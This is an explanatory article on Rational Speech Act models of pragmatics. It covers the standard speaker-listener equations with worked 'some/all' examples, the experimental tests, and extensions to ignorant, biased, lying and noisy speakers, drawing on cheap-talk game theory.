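# Rational Speech Act Models of Deceptive and Adversarial Communication

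## How the standard model works

The Rational Speech Act (RSA) framework is a family of probabilistic models of conversation. Each model contains a speaker, who chooses words by predicting how a listener will interpret them, and a listener, who infers from the words what the speaker meant. Both start from the literal meanings of words, but both can arrive at non-literal ones. Michael Frank and Noah Goodman, psychologists at Stanford University, introduced the framework in 2012. *Social Meaning in Large Language Models* (2026) calls it "the most prominent formal account" in the probabilistic branch of pragmatics, the study of what people convey beyond what their words mean.

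The standard model describes a speaker who wants to help the listener find the truth. In real conversation, people also misspeak, mishear, argue a case, mislead and lie. Researchers have adapted the model to cover such talk, usually by changing one particular term, so it helps to see the original equations first.

### Grice's account of conversation

The model builds on ideas that the British philosopher Paul Grice presented in lectures at Harvard in 1967. Grice (1975) observes in *Logic and Conversation* that talk is usually a joint effort with some accepted purpose. People therefore expect one another to contribute what that purpose requires at each point, an expectation Grice named the cooperative principle. It covers four groups of maxims. Quantity requires a speaker to give as much information as the exchange needs and no more. Quality requires her not to say what she believes is false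 or what she lacks evidence for. Relation has the single maxim "Be relevant", and Manner requires her to speak clearly, briefly and in good order.

Listeners use these expectations to infer things that a speaker has not said. A driver beside a stalled car says that he is out of petrol, and a passer-by answers that there is a garage round the corner. The answer would be pointless if the passer-by thought the garage was shut, so the driver concludes that it is probably open. Grice called something a speaker conveys in this way an implicature. In another of his examples, a teacher writes a reference for a philosophy job that praises the candidate's English and attendance and says nothing else. The reader knows that the teacher could have said more and infers that the candidate is no good at philosophy. An implicature is not part of what the words mean, and a speaker can cancel it without contradiction.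 The passer-by, for instance, could add "but I don't know whether it's open".

RSA researchers most often illustrate their models with the inference from "some" to "not all". "Alex ate some of the cookies" is literally true if Alex ate every one of them, yet listeners tend to assume that a few are left. Degen (2023), in *The Rational Speech Act Framework*, lays out the traditional explanation. If the speaker had known that Alex ate all of the cookies, she would have said so. She said only "some", and she was in a position to know, so Alex did not eat them all. On this account, the implicature does not come in degrees.

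Grice's maxims can also conflict, as when a speaker could be more informative only by guessing. Bergen, Levy and Goodman point out in *Pragmatic Reasoning through Semantic Inference* (2014) that theories in this tradition give no rule for weighing one maxim against another, so they cannot predict which interpretation a listener will choose. Grice wanted to treat talking as a variety of "purposive, indeed rational, behavior". RSA researchers follow this approach by replacing the list of maxims with a single quantity that a cooperative speaker tries to maximize, as Goodman and Frank explain in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* (2016).

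### The three layers

A modeller begins by listing the possible states of the world, the utterances available to the speaker, and the states in which each utterance is true. The function T(u, s) equals 1 if utterance u is true in state s, and 0 otherwise. The equations below follow *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021), with slightly simpler notation.

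At the bottom is the literal listener, L0, an imagined listener who believes whatever the words literally say and asks nothing about the person saying them:

L0(s | u) ∝ P(s) × T(u, s)

The left side is the probability that L0 assigns to state s after hearing u. P(s) is the prior, the probability that L0 assigned to s beforehand. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so one calculates the right side for every state and divides each result by the total to make the probabilities add up to 1. L0 rules out the states in which the utterance is false and keeps the relative probabilities of the others unchanged.

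The pragmatic speaker, S1, knows the true state and chooses her words by predicting their effect on L0. She gives each utterance a score, its utility:

U(u; s) = log L0(s | u) − C(u)

The first term rises with the probability that L0 would assign to the truth after hearing u. With its sign reversed it is the surprisal of the true state, a measure from information theory of how unexpected something is. Surprisal is zero for a certainty and grows as the event becomes less likely, so S1 is looking for words after which the truth would surprise the listener least. C(u) is the cost of the utterance, which can stand for its length or for the effort of finding the words. The scores then become choices:

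S1(u | s) ∝ exp(α × U(u; s))

This is the softmax rule, a standard way of turning scores into probabilities so that better options are chosen more often but not always. The rationality parameter α (alpha) sets how reliably the speaker picks the best option. When α is zero, she ignores the scores and chooses at random; as α grows, she gets closer to always choosing the utterance with the highest utility. If an utterance is false, L0 gives the true state probability zero, so the logarithm is minus infinity and S1 never says it.

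Last comes the pragmatic listener, L1, who asks why S1 chose these words:

L1(s | u) ∝ P(s) × S1(u | s)

This is Bayes' rule, the general method for revising beliefs in the light of evidence. It multiplies the prior probability of a hypothesis by the likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis were true. Here the evidence is that the speaker said u, and the speaker model supplies the likelihood. L1 therefore considers how likely a speaker in a given state would be to say u, whereas L0 considers only whether u is true in that state.

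### "Some" and "all", worked through

In a simple example, there are three possible states: Alex ate none of the cookies, some but not all, or all. The speaker can say "none", "some" or "all". The states have equal prior probability, and the utterance-cost term is zero. "Some" is literally true in the last two states, so the literal listener, L0, assigns each a probability of 1/2 after hearing it.

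Suppose that Alex ate all the cookies. L0 would assign this state probability 1 after hearing "all" and 1/2 after hearing "some". Without costs and with α at 1, the softmax rule makes S1's choice probabilities proportional to these values, so she says "all" with probability 2/3 and "some" with probability 1/3. If Alex ate only some of the cookies, "some" is the only true thing S1 can say, so she says it with probability 1. S1 is therefore three times as likely to say "some" in this state as in the other. Since the priors are equal, on hearing "some", L1 assigns probability 3/4 to "some but not all" and 1/4 to "all".

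A more reliable speaker makes the inference stronger. When α is 4, the weight of "some" in the "all" state falls from 1/2 to (1/2)⁴, or 1/16, so S1 says "some" in that state with probability 1/17. L1's belief in "some but not all" rises to 17/18. The table gives the figures for "some" at both values of α.

| True state | L0 hears "some" | S1 says "some" (α = 1) | L1 hears "some" (α = 1) | S1 says "some" (α = 4) | L1 hears "some" (α = 4) |
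|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Some but not all | 1/2 | 1 | 3/4 | 1 | 17/18 |
| All | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/17 | 1/18 |

The implicature in this model is a matter of degree. It is the shift in the probability that Alex did not finish the plate, from L0's 1/2 to L1's 3/4 or 17/18, and L1 never entirely rules out that Alex did. The size of the shift also depends on how many states the modeller distinguishes. Degen works the same example with four cookies and five equally likely states, from none eaten to four. On hearing "some", L0 now gives only 1/4 to the state where all four are gone, so "some" is a poorer way to report it. With α at 1, S1 says "some" in that state one time in five, and L1's belief in "all" drops to 1/16.

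L1's interpretation also depends on its prior. Suppose everyone knows that Alex usually eats everything on the plate, so L1 starts with probability 0.8 on "all" and 0.1 on each of the other states. L0 keeps equal priors, a choice that Stanford SOIL's *Introducing the Rational Speech Act framework*, an online textbook chapter, traces to the 2012 model. With α at 1, hearing "some" lowers L1's belief in "all" from 0.8 to about 0.73, so "all" is still the best guess. A listener who took "some" literally would instead raise that belief to about 0.89, because the word's literal meaning rules out only "none".

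Cost matters when the speaker could use a longer, more exact phrase. If "some but not all" is added to the list of utterances at no cost, the implicature disappears. A speaker in the middle state now prefers the exact phrase and says plain "some" only a third of the time, the same rate as in the "all" state, so on hearing "some", L1's belief in "some but not all" returns to 1/2. Linguists call this the symmetry problem. Traditional accounts usually handle it by restricting which alternatives count. In RSA, a cost on the longer phrase is enough to restore the implicature. If that cost is log 4 (about 1.4), S1 says plain "some" two-thirds of the time in the middle state, and L1's belief in "some but not all" rises to 2/3.

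Grice's maxims are still recognisable in the model. Scontras and colleagues show that, with equal priors, S1's probability of choosing an utterance is a product of three factors: whether it is true, how few states it is true in, and how low its cost is. These correspond to Quality, Quantity and Manner. α affects only the second and third, which fits Grice's remark that the other maxims apply only once a speaker is being truthful. The basic model has no factor for Relation, but Goodman and Frank add it by scoring only what the listener learns about the topic of conversation.

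### What the recursion describes

In principle, the reasoning could continue past L1. A second speaker could choose her words with L1 in mind, and a second listener could reason about her. In the cookie example with α at 1, that extra round raises the listener's probability from 3/4 to 5/6. Without a stopping point, the speaker would need a model of the listener, which would contain a model of the speaker, and so on forever. The online essay *Exploring the Rational Speech Act framework* describes the usual solution, which is to make each inner model simpler than the one around it until the series ends in an agent who does no strategic reasoning. In the standard model, that agent is L0.

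Goodman and Frank present RSA as a computational-level description, a term from the vision scientist David Marr. Such a description states what problem people solve and what would count as a good solution, but doesn't specify the mental steps they take to reach it. The layers are therefore not meant as a list of thoughts that pass through a listener's head. Goodman and Frank add that many processes could implement the same model, and that nobody yet knows which best matches the speed of human understanding. Grice's own account has a similar status. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005), in a version revised in 2026, describes it as a picture of how people could reason "in principle if not in fact".

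*Conversational Implicatures* (2025) objects to the bottom layer of the model, arguing that a literal listener has no useful place in Grice's scheme and that a speaker who plans for one is better described as naive than as pragmatic. The objection seems fair as a description of real conversations, since few speakers believe they are talking to someone who takes every word literally. But RSA modellers do not generally claim that speakers believe this. Degen calls L0 a "dummy" component that connects the calculation to the literal meanings of words. Experiments can instead test whether people's choices and interpretations match the probabilities produced by the model's top layer.

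### The first test

Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, ran the first such test. They showed people three simple objects on a web page, such as a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and asked them to divide a stake of 100 between possible answers. One group played the speaker and bet on which word they would use for a particular object, such as "blue" or "circle". A second group bet on which object a speaker meant by a single word. A third group did the same for a word they did not know. The third group's bets measured how much each object stood out without an informative word, and Frank and Goodman used them as the prior.

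Frank and Goodman's *Supplementary Materials for Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (2012) reports a sample of 745 people in the United States, with 206 speakers, 263 listeners and 276 in the group that supplied the prior. Each person contributed one trial. The displays fell into seven types, according to how many objects shared a colour, shape or texture with the target. When α is 1 and costs are equal, the speaker equation predicts that speakers choose among the true words in inverse proportion to the number of objects each one fits. A speaker who means the blue circle should say "circle" two times in three, since "circle" fits one object and "blue" fits two. A speaker who means the blue square should say "blue" and "square" equally often, since each fits two objects. A listener who hears "blue", and finds no object more salient than another, should therefore favour the blue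 square over the blue circle by 60 to 40.

The model's predictions correlated with speakers' bets at r = 0.98, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship, and with listeners' bets at 0.99. The listener correlation fell to 0.87 after excluding trivial predictions, where the word fitted only one object or did not fit the object at all. The prior alone did not correlate significantly with listeners' bets (r = 0.19).

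Later work suggests that the listener result is much weaker than it first appeared. In *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*, Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021) re-examined the 2012 materials and found that reasoning about the speaker could single out an object in only about 17 percent of the items. In roughly a third, the word alone identified the object, and in about 40 percent, reasoning could not identify it. They then repeated the experiment with 3,374 participants and a wider range of displays, and compared RSA with a literal listener that used only word meanings and the prior. RSA again fitted the listeners well (0.87), but the literal listener fitted them slightly but significantly better (0.89). In the displays that reasoning could solve, people who heard a colour word picked the object RSA favours 49 percent of the time, about what guessing between the two matching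 objects would produce. A second experiment with similar displays found some sign of the inference, with 64 percent choosing the favoured object after a colour word but only 45 percent after a shape word.

The speaker half of the model predicted behavior much better. Sikos and colleagues found a correlation of 0.93 between its predictions and speakers' choices. The 2012 experiment is therefore good evidence that people choose informative words, as S1 does, but rather poor evidence that listeners in a one-off web task reason about that choice, as L1 does.

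Tasks closer to ordinary conversation support L1 more strongly. Goodman and Frank describe an experiment by Goodman and Andreas Stuhlmüller (2013) in which participants interpreted statements such as "some of the letters had checks inside," knowing whether the speaker had opened all the letters or only a few. Their interpretations depended on how much the speaker had seen, as RSA predicted. L0 could not reproduce that pattern because its equation doesn't include the speaker.

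## What the model assumes about the speaker

The cooperative speaker of the standard model wants the listener to learn the truth. The equations also assume that she never says anything false, that she knows the state of the world, that the listener perceives exactly the words she chose, and that both parties know all of this. Each assumption can fail on its own. For example, a lawyer can argue for one side without saying anything false, and a well-meaning friend can be badly informed. The table shows where each assumption appears in the equations and what a modeller can replace it with.

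| Assumption | Where it sits | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | The logarithm in S1's utility, which is minus infinity for a false utterance | A rule that permits some falsehoods, or a finite penalty for them |
| Shared goal | The rest of the utility, which rewards only belief in the true state | A reward for belief in a conclusion the speaker has chosen |
| Knowledge | S1 chooses her words given the true state s | An average over the states she thinks possible |
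| Perfect channel | L0 and L1 reason from the same u that S1 chose | A probability of perceiving one word when the speaker meant another |
| Common knowledge | L1 reasons with the equation that the actual speaker follows | Uncertainty about the speaker's motive and knowledge |

Truthfulness and the shared goal are easy to confuse because a single expression carries both. Writing out L0's calculation separates them:

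log L0(s | u) = log T(u, s) − log P(u is true) + log P(s)

The term log T(u, s) bans false utterances and adds nothing to the score of a true one. P(u is true) is the total prior probability of the states that fit the utterance, and subtracting its logarithm rewards the speaker for utterances that rule out a lot. The last term, log P(s), is the same for every utterance, so it doesn't affect her choice. A modeller can therefore remove the ban or replace the reward without changing the other.

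*Assertion and Belief* (2026) drops the requirement that the speaker's utterances be true. It studies Moore's paradox, the oddity of saying "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." It replaces log T(u, s) with log A(s, u), where A is 1 if the norms of the speaker's activity allow her to say u in state s, and 0 otherwise. Someone reading a text aloud is not asserting it, so A can be 1 even when the sentence is false. The speaker still prefers the most informative utterance she is allowed. The persuasive speakers discussed later mostly keep to true sentences, but they have a goal other than giving the listener accurate beliefs.

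*Flout at Your Own Risk* (2026) describes the RSA framework as assuming "rational, informative speakers", but the two adjectives describe different parts of the model. The speaker's rationality depends on α, while her informativeness depends on what the utility rewards, so a competent liar can be as rational as an honest speaker.

Common knowledge enters the model through L1's use of the equation for a cooperative S1, rather than through a separate symbol. If the actual speaker follows a different equation, L1's calculation will not reveal it. Suppose that Alex ate all the cookies and the speaker, who wants Alex to look restrained, truthfully says "some". In the earlier calculation with α at 1, L0 gave "all" a probability of 1/2 and L1 gave it only 1/4. L1 is further from the truth because it assumes the speaker is cooperative.

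### Ignorance is not deceit

A speaker can lack knowledge and still be perfectly honest. Goodman and Stuhlmüller (2013), in *Knowledge and Implicature*, modelled a speaker who has seen only part of the facts. There are three apples, each red or not, and she looks at some of them. Let a be the number she has looked at, her access, and let o be what she observed. She scores each utterance by averaging over the states that her observation leaves open:

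S1(u | o, a) ∝ exp(α × Σₛ P(s | o, a) × log L0(s | u))

The listener knows a but not o, so he averages over the observations she might have made:

S1(u | s, a) = Σₒ S1(u | o, a) × P(o | s, a)

The listener then applies Bayes' rule as before. The speaker's utility has not changed. She still wants him to believe the truth, and she tries to choose the best utterance for that goal given what she has seen.

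Suppose first that she has looked at all three apples and all are red. L0 gives this state a probability of 1 after "all" and 1/3 after "some". With α at 3.4, the value that best fitted the experiments below, she says "some" only about 2 percent of the time, so a listener who hears "some" can be fairly sure that not all are red. If she has looked at only two apples and both are red, "all" might be false. The average for "all" is minus infinity if it is false in even one possible state, so she has to say "some" whatever the colour of the third apple. A listener who knows what she has looked at therefore learns nothing about that apple from her not saying "all".

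The same arithmetic makes this speaker much more cautious than Grice required, since he asked only for adequate evidence. Even if she is 99 percent sure of something, the 1 percent chance that it is false gives the utterance a score of minus infinity, so she will never say it.

The first experiment, with 50 people recruited online, used the story about letters and five others like it. Participants learned that the letters almost always have checks inside. The speaker, Laura, then said on the phone how many of the day's three letters she had looked at, and that some of the letters had checks. Participants divided $100 between the possible numbers of checks both before and after her statement. They also bet on whether Laura knew the exact number.

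When Laura had looked at all three letters, participants bet far more on two checks than on three. When she had looked at only one or two, they did not bet significantly more on two checks than on three. With only about 30 trials in each of these conditions, the lack of a significant difference would be weak evidence by itself. The more important comparison is across conditions. Participants bet significantly less on three checks when Laura had looked at all three letters than in either of the other conditions.

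Not everyone accepted that Laura knew only about the letters she mentioned. Participants still bet an average of $27 that she knew the exact number when she had looked at one letter, and $35 when she had looked at two. For the main tests, Goodman and Stuhlmüller kept only the 105 of 150 trials in which a participant bet at least $70 on the expected answer.

The second experiment, with another 50 participants, used number words to test a finer prediction, which assumes that "one" literally means "at least one". If Laura has looked at two letters and says that one has a check, there cannot be three checks, because she would then have seen two and said "two". But the unopened letter could still contain a second check. The listener should therefore draw half of the usual inference, ruling out three but not two. As predicted, participants bet significantly more on one check than on three, but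 not significantly more on one than on two. A rule that switches off implicatures whenever the speaker is not fully informed would not predict this pattern.

Across both experiments, the model's predictions correlated with the average bets at r = 0.96. This somewhat overstates how well the model predicts, because the researchers fitted α and the prior to the same bets. In a second analysis, they restored the excluded trials and used each participant's own bets about the prior and about Laura's knowledge. The correlation was then 0.95 for the average bets, with a median of 0.75 for individual participants. Together with the half-inference, these correlations are good evidence that listeners consider what a speaker knows.

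The model's speaker may have seen too little, but what she has seen is always accurate, so she cannot be honestly mistaken. She also cannot lie about how much she has seen, because the model treats this as common knowledge. Outside the model, if Laura had opened all three letters, found one empty and wanted to hide it, she could say that she had opened only two. If the listener believed her, "some" would no longer suggest "not all", because he would think she did not know what was in the third letter.

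In their article, Goodman and Stuhlmüller present informing the listener as one example of a speaker's social goals, and they add in a note that modellers could build other motives into the utility. They do not say that cooperative speakers are the framework's most limiting idealisation, although Madhyastha (2026) credits them with that observation in *A Cognitively Grounded Bayesian Framework for Misinformation Susceptibility*.

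### When interests differ

Researchers have been slow to take up that option. *Strategic Dialogue Assessment* (2025) notes that RSA does not enforce cooperation, but that its users have mostly applied it to traditional Gricean inferences, such as reading "some" as "some but not all". *Pragmatics in Language Grounding* (Fried, Tomlin and colleagues, 2022) surveys a range of tasks used to build and test computer models of conversation, and all the two-way dialogues it covers involve partners with a shared goal. Jessica Keiser, a philosopher at the University of Leeds, makes a similar complaint about the philosophy of language in a book arguing for a less idealised theory. Chris Cummins's *Noncooperative Communication* (2025), in the Annual Review of Linguistics, now surveys the neglected subject.

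Listeners also draw inferences from what unhelpful speakers say. In an example from *Relevance in Cooperation and Conflict* (Franke, de Jager and van Rooij, 2009), one person asks "Where are you going?" and the other answers "Out." The answer makes it very clear that the speaker does not want to say more, but a theory that assumes full cooperation has trouble explaining how. The paper proposes including the speaker's preferences in the model, as game theorists do. In a signalling game, a sender who knows the state of the world sends a message to a receiver, who then acts. Each one's payoff depends on the state and the action. Gricean cooperation is the special case in which the two payoffs are identical.

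*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes communication between a sender and a receiver whose interests partly conflict. Its model is the standard account of cheap talk, meaning messages that don't directly affect payoffs and that the sender can use in any state. Suppose a project officer knows what share of a fund her project needs. This share, θ (theta), is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Her manager hears her report and chooses a grant, g. He wants the grant to match the need, so his payoff is −(θ − g)². She wants slightly more than the project needs, so hers is −(θ + b − g)², where b is her bias.

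The manager cannot rely on exact reports, because if he believed them, the officer would add b to her figure, and he would then have reason to stop believing it. Crawford and Sobel proved that in every equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone, the sender in effect reports only which of several intervals θ lies in. Kono and Kandori's (2021) *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel* corrects errors in the proof and leaves the theorem intact.

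The intervals follow from a condition that Wolitzky (2024) sets out in *Lecture 4*, from a course at MIT. On hearing an interval, the manager grants its midpoint. An officer whose need lies exactly on the boundary between two intervals must be indifferent between the two grants, since otherwise officers close to her would change their reports. Her ideal grant, the boundary plus b, must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints. If θₙ is the nth boundary, this works out as

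θₙ₊₁ = 2θₙ − θₙ₋₁ + 4b

so each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b. If the lowest has length x, then N intervals have a total length of Nx + 2N(N − 1)b, which has to equal 1. Since x must be positive, N intervals are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1.

With a bias of 1/20, that quantity is 0.6 for three intervals and 1.2 for four, so the officer can convey at most three. The boundaries fall at about 0.13 and 0.47. She can say that her need is low, medium or high, and the manager will grant about 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73. An officer who needs 0.10 would like 0.15. Saying "low" gets her too little, but saying "medium" would overshoot by more, so she has no reason to exaggerate. Once b reaches 1/4, even two intervals are impossible and the manager learns nothing.

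The officer's bias also hurts her. With three intervals, the manager's average squared error is about 0.016, compared with 0.083 if the officer said nothing. Her expected loss is his plus b², or about 0.018. If she could bind herself to report the exact truth, her loss would fall to only b², which is 0.0025.

When the sender's and receiver's interests are completely opposed, the sender's messages don't help the receiver. Any information that helped the receiver would hurt the sender, so she would change her messages to remove it. Wolitzky notes that every equilibrium of such a game gives both sides the same payoffs as "babbling", in which the sender's messages are unrelated to the facts.

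A speaker who only wants to make a sale can sometimes still give useful information. If she has one product and wants the buyer to take it whatever its quality, the buyer learns nothing from her praise. But Wolitzky describes a seller with two products, whose values to the buyer are independent and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The buyer will take at most one, and the value of buying nothing is drawn in the same way. If the seller says which product is better, the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3. She gains nothing by naming the worse one, because either recommendation sells equally well. The result may be fragile, since even a slight preference for selling one product could determine what she says.

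Goodman and Stuhlmüller point out that game theorists usually assume perfect optimisation and very deep reasoning about the other player, whereas their own RSA model has one layer of such reasoning and a speaker who sometimes chooses badly. In an equilibrium of these games, the receiver's beliefs already allow for the sender's strategy, so she cannot systematically mislead him about how often each state holds when a given message is sent. An RSA listener can be wrong about what kind of speaker he faces, and the speaker can then mislead him systematically.

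### What counts as a lie

If receivers account for every way a speaker might deceive them, it is hard to say what would count as a lie. Davis, in the forum post *Maybe Lying Can’t Exist?!*, traces the difficulty to how signalling games treat meaning. In these games, a signal has no meaning beyond the states that its use makes probable. Suppose someone says "dog" while pointing at a dog four times in five, and at a tree the fifth time. His usage fits both lying a fifth of the time and correctly using a word that means "probably a dog, possibly a tree".

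Davis first tries to define deception without mentioning meaning. Under this definition, a signal is deceptive if it lowers the probability the receiver gives to the true state and benefits the sender. The test case is a firefly that flashes to attract mates. For an approaching firefly, a given patch of forest has a 1/3 chance of holding a mate, a 1/6 chance of holding a predator, and a 1/2 chance of holding nothing. At first only mates flash, so a flash raises the probability of a mate to 1. Then a predator evolves the same flash. When it flashes, its prey lowers the probability of a predator from 1/6 to 0, so the signal meets the definition.

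But suppose the prey adapts. If every mate and every predator flashes, the prey should respond to a flash by assigning a probability of 2/3 to a mate and 1/3 to a predator. The predator's flash then raises the probability of the true state, that a predator is present, from 1/6 to 1/3. It therefore no longer counts as deceptive, even though the predator still catches fireflies with it. Davis quotes the philosophers Don Fallis and Peter Lewis, who accept this conclusion and say the signal merely seems deceptive.

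A reader's comment on the post describes a case where that is hard to accept. In a population, 49 percent of people are good and truthful, 49 percent are evil and truthful, and 2 percent are evil liars. A stranger says that he is good. The probability that he is an evil liar rises from 2 to about 4 percent, so if he is one, his listener now assigns a higher probability to the exact truth. But the probability that he is good rises from 49 to 96 percent, which is what he wanted. The proposed definition goes wrong because it uses only the probability of the true state, which depends on how finely one divides the states. If the only possibilities are "good" and "evil", the same statement makes the listener much less accurate. The firefly case changes in the same way if the states are "mate" and "no mate".

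Counting states more sensibly might make a definition of misleading someone work, but it would not define lying. A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false, so the statement must have a meaning that doesn't depend on how often people abuse it. Davis reports that Brian Skyrms and Jeffrey Barrett propose taking this meaning from the parts of the game where sender and receiver have a common interest. The flash means "mate" because that is what it conveys between fireflies who both gain from being understood, and predators exploit this existing meaning.

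RSA gets a similar result by stipulating that the literal meaning of each utterance, given by T(u, s), does not depend on the speaker's motives. A lie is then an utterance that is false in the state the speaker believes to be actual, and a misleading statement is a true one that moves the listener towards a false belief. L1 can learn to distrust a speaker without revising these literal meanings. For example, a suspicious listener may conclude very little about the cookies when a notorious liar says "all".

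A small amount of literal-mindedness can also make a difference in economists' models. Babbling is always an equilibrium in cheap talk, even when more informative equilibria exist. Wolitzky describes a way of choosing between them in which messages have literal meanings and there is a tiny chance that the sender is simply honest and that the receiver believes whatever he hears. Alternatively, lying may reduce the sender's payoff by a tiny amount. If higher messages also go with higher states and actions, either assumption leaves only the most informative equilibrium in the project officer's case. L0 also believes whatever it hears, but it is only an imagined listener.

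*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most earlier economic work into models where agents can withhold information but cannot lie, and models of cheap talk. The standard RSA speaker is of the first kind. If a modeller changes only the speaker's goal, the speaker can mislead by choosing which truths to tell. If the modeller also puts a finite penalty on falsehood, the speaker can lie. *The Tiglath Pileser principle and models of persuasion* (2026) discusses a different limit on lying. Its speakers want to persuade whatever the truth is, but their limited rationality keeps their lies tied to it. A listener can then learn, over many exchanges, how their claims relate to the facts.

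RSA requires the modeller to supply the truth table T. The equations cannot determine whether a man who says "dog" at a tree is lying or speaking another dialect, because T already fixes what "dog" means. They also don't explain why literal meanings survive in a community that contains liars. Franke and colleagues find this puzzling, since a convention cannot become established unless people use words systematically and mostly truthfully. Drawing on work by Jean-Louis Dessalles, they propose that speakers gain status with the whole group by providing useful information. That would explain why people compete to speak and why listeners check what they hear for accuracy. Listeners can also choose whom to consult, which gives speakers a reason to prove themselves reliable. The account fits everyday observation well enough, but they admit that it is speculative as an explanation of the origins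 of language.

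## Noise and speaker error

A speaker who knows the truth and wants to share it can still fail to communicate it. She may drop a word or say the wrong one, traffic may drown her out, or the listener's attention may wander. Researchers call these accidents noise and treat conversation as a noisy channel, in which the words the listener perceives may differ from those the speaker intended. Noise is a possible innocent explanation for a false or odd statement, so a listener who suspects deceit has to consider it first.

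### Guessing the intended sentence

Noisy-channel models start from Bayes' rule. Let u be the utterance the speaker intended and h what the listener heard:

P(u | h) ∝ P(u) × N(h | u)

P(u) is the prior probability that a speaker would intend the sentence u, which depends on how plausible its meaning is and how common its grammar is. The noise model N(h | u) is the probability of hearing h when the speaker intended u. The listener weighs each sentence's prior probability against how much error it would take to turn that sentence into h.

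*Rational integration of noisy evidence and prior semantic expectations in sentence interpretation* (Gibson, Bergen and Piantadosi, 2013) tested this account with sentences such as "The mother gave the candle the daughter." Literally, the candle receives the daughter, but the speaker may have meant "to the daughter" and dropped the "to". Suppose, to use invented figures, that people intend the ordinary meaning 999 times as often as the odd one, and that "to" goes missing once in a thousand sentences. The two meanings are then about equally likely. If "to" goes missing twice as often, the ordinary meaning becomes about twice as likely as the odd one.

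A plausible meaning is harder to recover from "The ball kicked the girl". The speaker might have intended "The ball was kicked by the girl", but then two words must have been dropped. If each is dropped independently once in a thousand times, the odds favor the literal reading by about a thousand to one.

### Noise in the three layers

This decoding rule doesn't explain why a speaker chooses one sentence over another. Standard RSA does, but it assumes that every word arrives intact. Bergen and Goodman (2014), in *The strategic use of noise in pragmatic reasoning*, combined the two, and a journal version with the same title followed in 2015. They changed three equations. The literal listener now considers every utterance that the speaker might have intended:

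L0(s | h) ∝ P(s) × Σᵤ T(u, s) × P(u) × N(h | u)

For each state s, L0 adds up the utterances that are true in s, giving more weight to those that people often intend and that noise could easily have turned into h. The speaker doesn't know what the listener will hear, so she averages over the possibilities:

U(u; s) = Σₕ N(h | u) × log L0(s | h) − C(u)

She turns these utilities into choices with the softmax rule, as before. The pragmatic listener then allows both for her choice of words and for what may have happened to them on the way:

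L1(s | h) ∝ P(s) × Σᵤ S1(u | s) × N(h | u)

If the channel is perfect, h is always the same as u, and these equations reduce to the standard ones.

Noise also softens the ban on false utterances. In the cookie example, with three equally likely states, no costs and α at 1, suppose that noise swaps "some" and "all" 1 percent of the time. When L0 hears "all", it assigns a probability of about 0.01 to Alex having eaten only some of the cookies, because the speaker may have said "some". The logarithm of 0.01 is about −4.6, a large but finite penalty. A speaker who knows that Alex ate only some of the cookies will therefore say "all" about 2 percent of the time. She isn't lying, since she gains nothing from the false belief. She is making an error, because the softmax rule gives poor choices some probability when their penalty is finite.

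The model thus contains two kinds of speaker error. The speaker sometimes chooses a poor utterance. How often she does so depends on α, and she chooses worse utterances less often. Noise affects her words after she has chosen them, and its frequency doesn't depend on how much harm it causes.

### Why "Bob" is enough

Standard RSA cannot on its own interpret the fragment "Bob" as an answer to "Who went to the movies?", because T(u, s) applies only to complete statements that are true or false. A modeller could add a grammatical rule for answers to questions, but people also use fragments when nobody has asked anything. In one of Bergen and Goodman's examples, A thinks he has discovered the culprit, and B exclaims "The butler!" Bergen and Goodman propose that listeners understand fragments through general reasoning about noise.

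Suppose that either Alice went to the movies, Bob did, or nobody did, and that the grammar provides one full sentence for each case. L0 assumes that people intend only full sentences, so it interprets "Bob" as a corrupted full sentence. Noise could have produced it by deleting the last four words of "Bob went to the movies". To get "Bob" from "Alice went to the movies", noise would also have to replace the name. The first explanation requires fewer errors, so L0 concludes that Bob went.

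The conclusion hardly depends on how common noise is. If noise deletes each word independently with a probability of 1%, it will delete exactly those four words in about one in 100 million sentences. But L0 has already heard "Bob", so only the relative probabilities of the possible explanations matter. In a simplified version, the only possible noise is the loss of everything after the name, with probability δ (delta). L0's score for "Bob went" is then proportional to δ, and its score for each of the other states is zero. Dividing by the total gives "Bob went" a probability of δ/δ, which is 1. Linglib, an online library of formalised linguistic models, includes a proof of this result for every δ above zero. When δ is zero, the calculation becomes 0/0, so L0's interpretation of the fragment is undefined.

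S1 knows how L0 will react, so she can leave out the four words on purpose. Suppose that each word costs 0.5 and α is 1. "Bob" then costs 0.5 and the full sentence 2.5, while both leave L0 almost certain of the truth. If these are her only options, she will say "Bob" about 88 percent of the time. L1 expects this and treats the fragment as a deliberate choice. An accident that almost never happens can therefore support a habit that speakers follow most of the time, although nobody in the model ever gives "Bob" a literal meaning of its own. (Linglib's version omits this step. Its speaker intends only full sentences, so fragments arise only by accident.)

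S1 mildly exploits L0 by deliberately doing what L0 takes for an accident. This is honest because her goal remains cooperative.

### Why stress suggests "only Bob"

In the second model, the speaker can reduce the noise. "BOB went to the movies", with stress on the name, suggests that nobody else went, while the same sentence without stress leaves this more open. Many linguists explain the difference by saying that stress has its own meaning. Bergen and Goodman instead start with how stress affects hearing. A stressed word is louder and longer, so the listener is less likely to mishear it. A speaker who makes this extra effort presumably has a reason, which the listener can try to infer.

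In this model, Alice went alone, Bob went alone, or both went. The speaker may know exactly who went, or she may know only that Bob did. Noise affects 1 percent of words, and stressing a word halves that rate. If the speaker knows that only Bob went and the listener mishears "Bob" as "Alice", the listener will believe something false. If she knows that Bob went but isn't sure about Alice, the same mistake does less damage, because Alice may have gone too. A speaker who knows that Bob went alone therefore has more reason to stress "Bob", so the stress is evidence that she knows he went alone.

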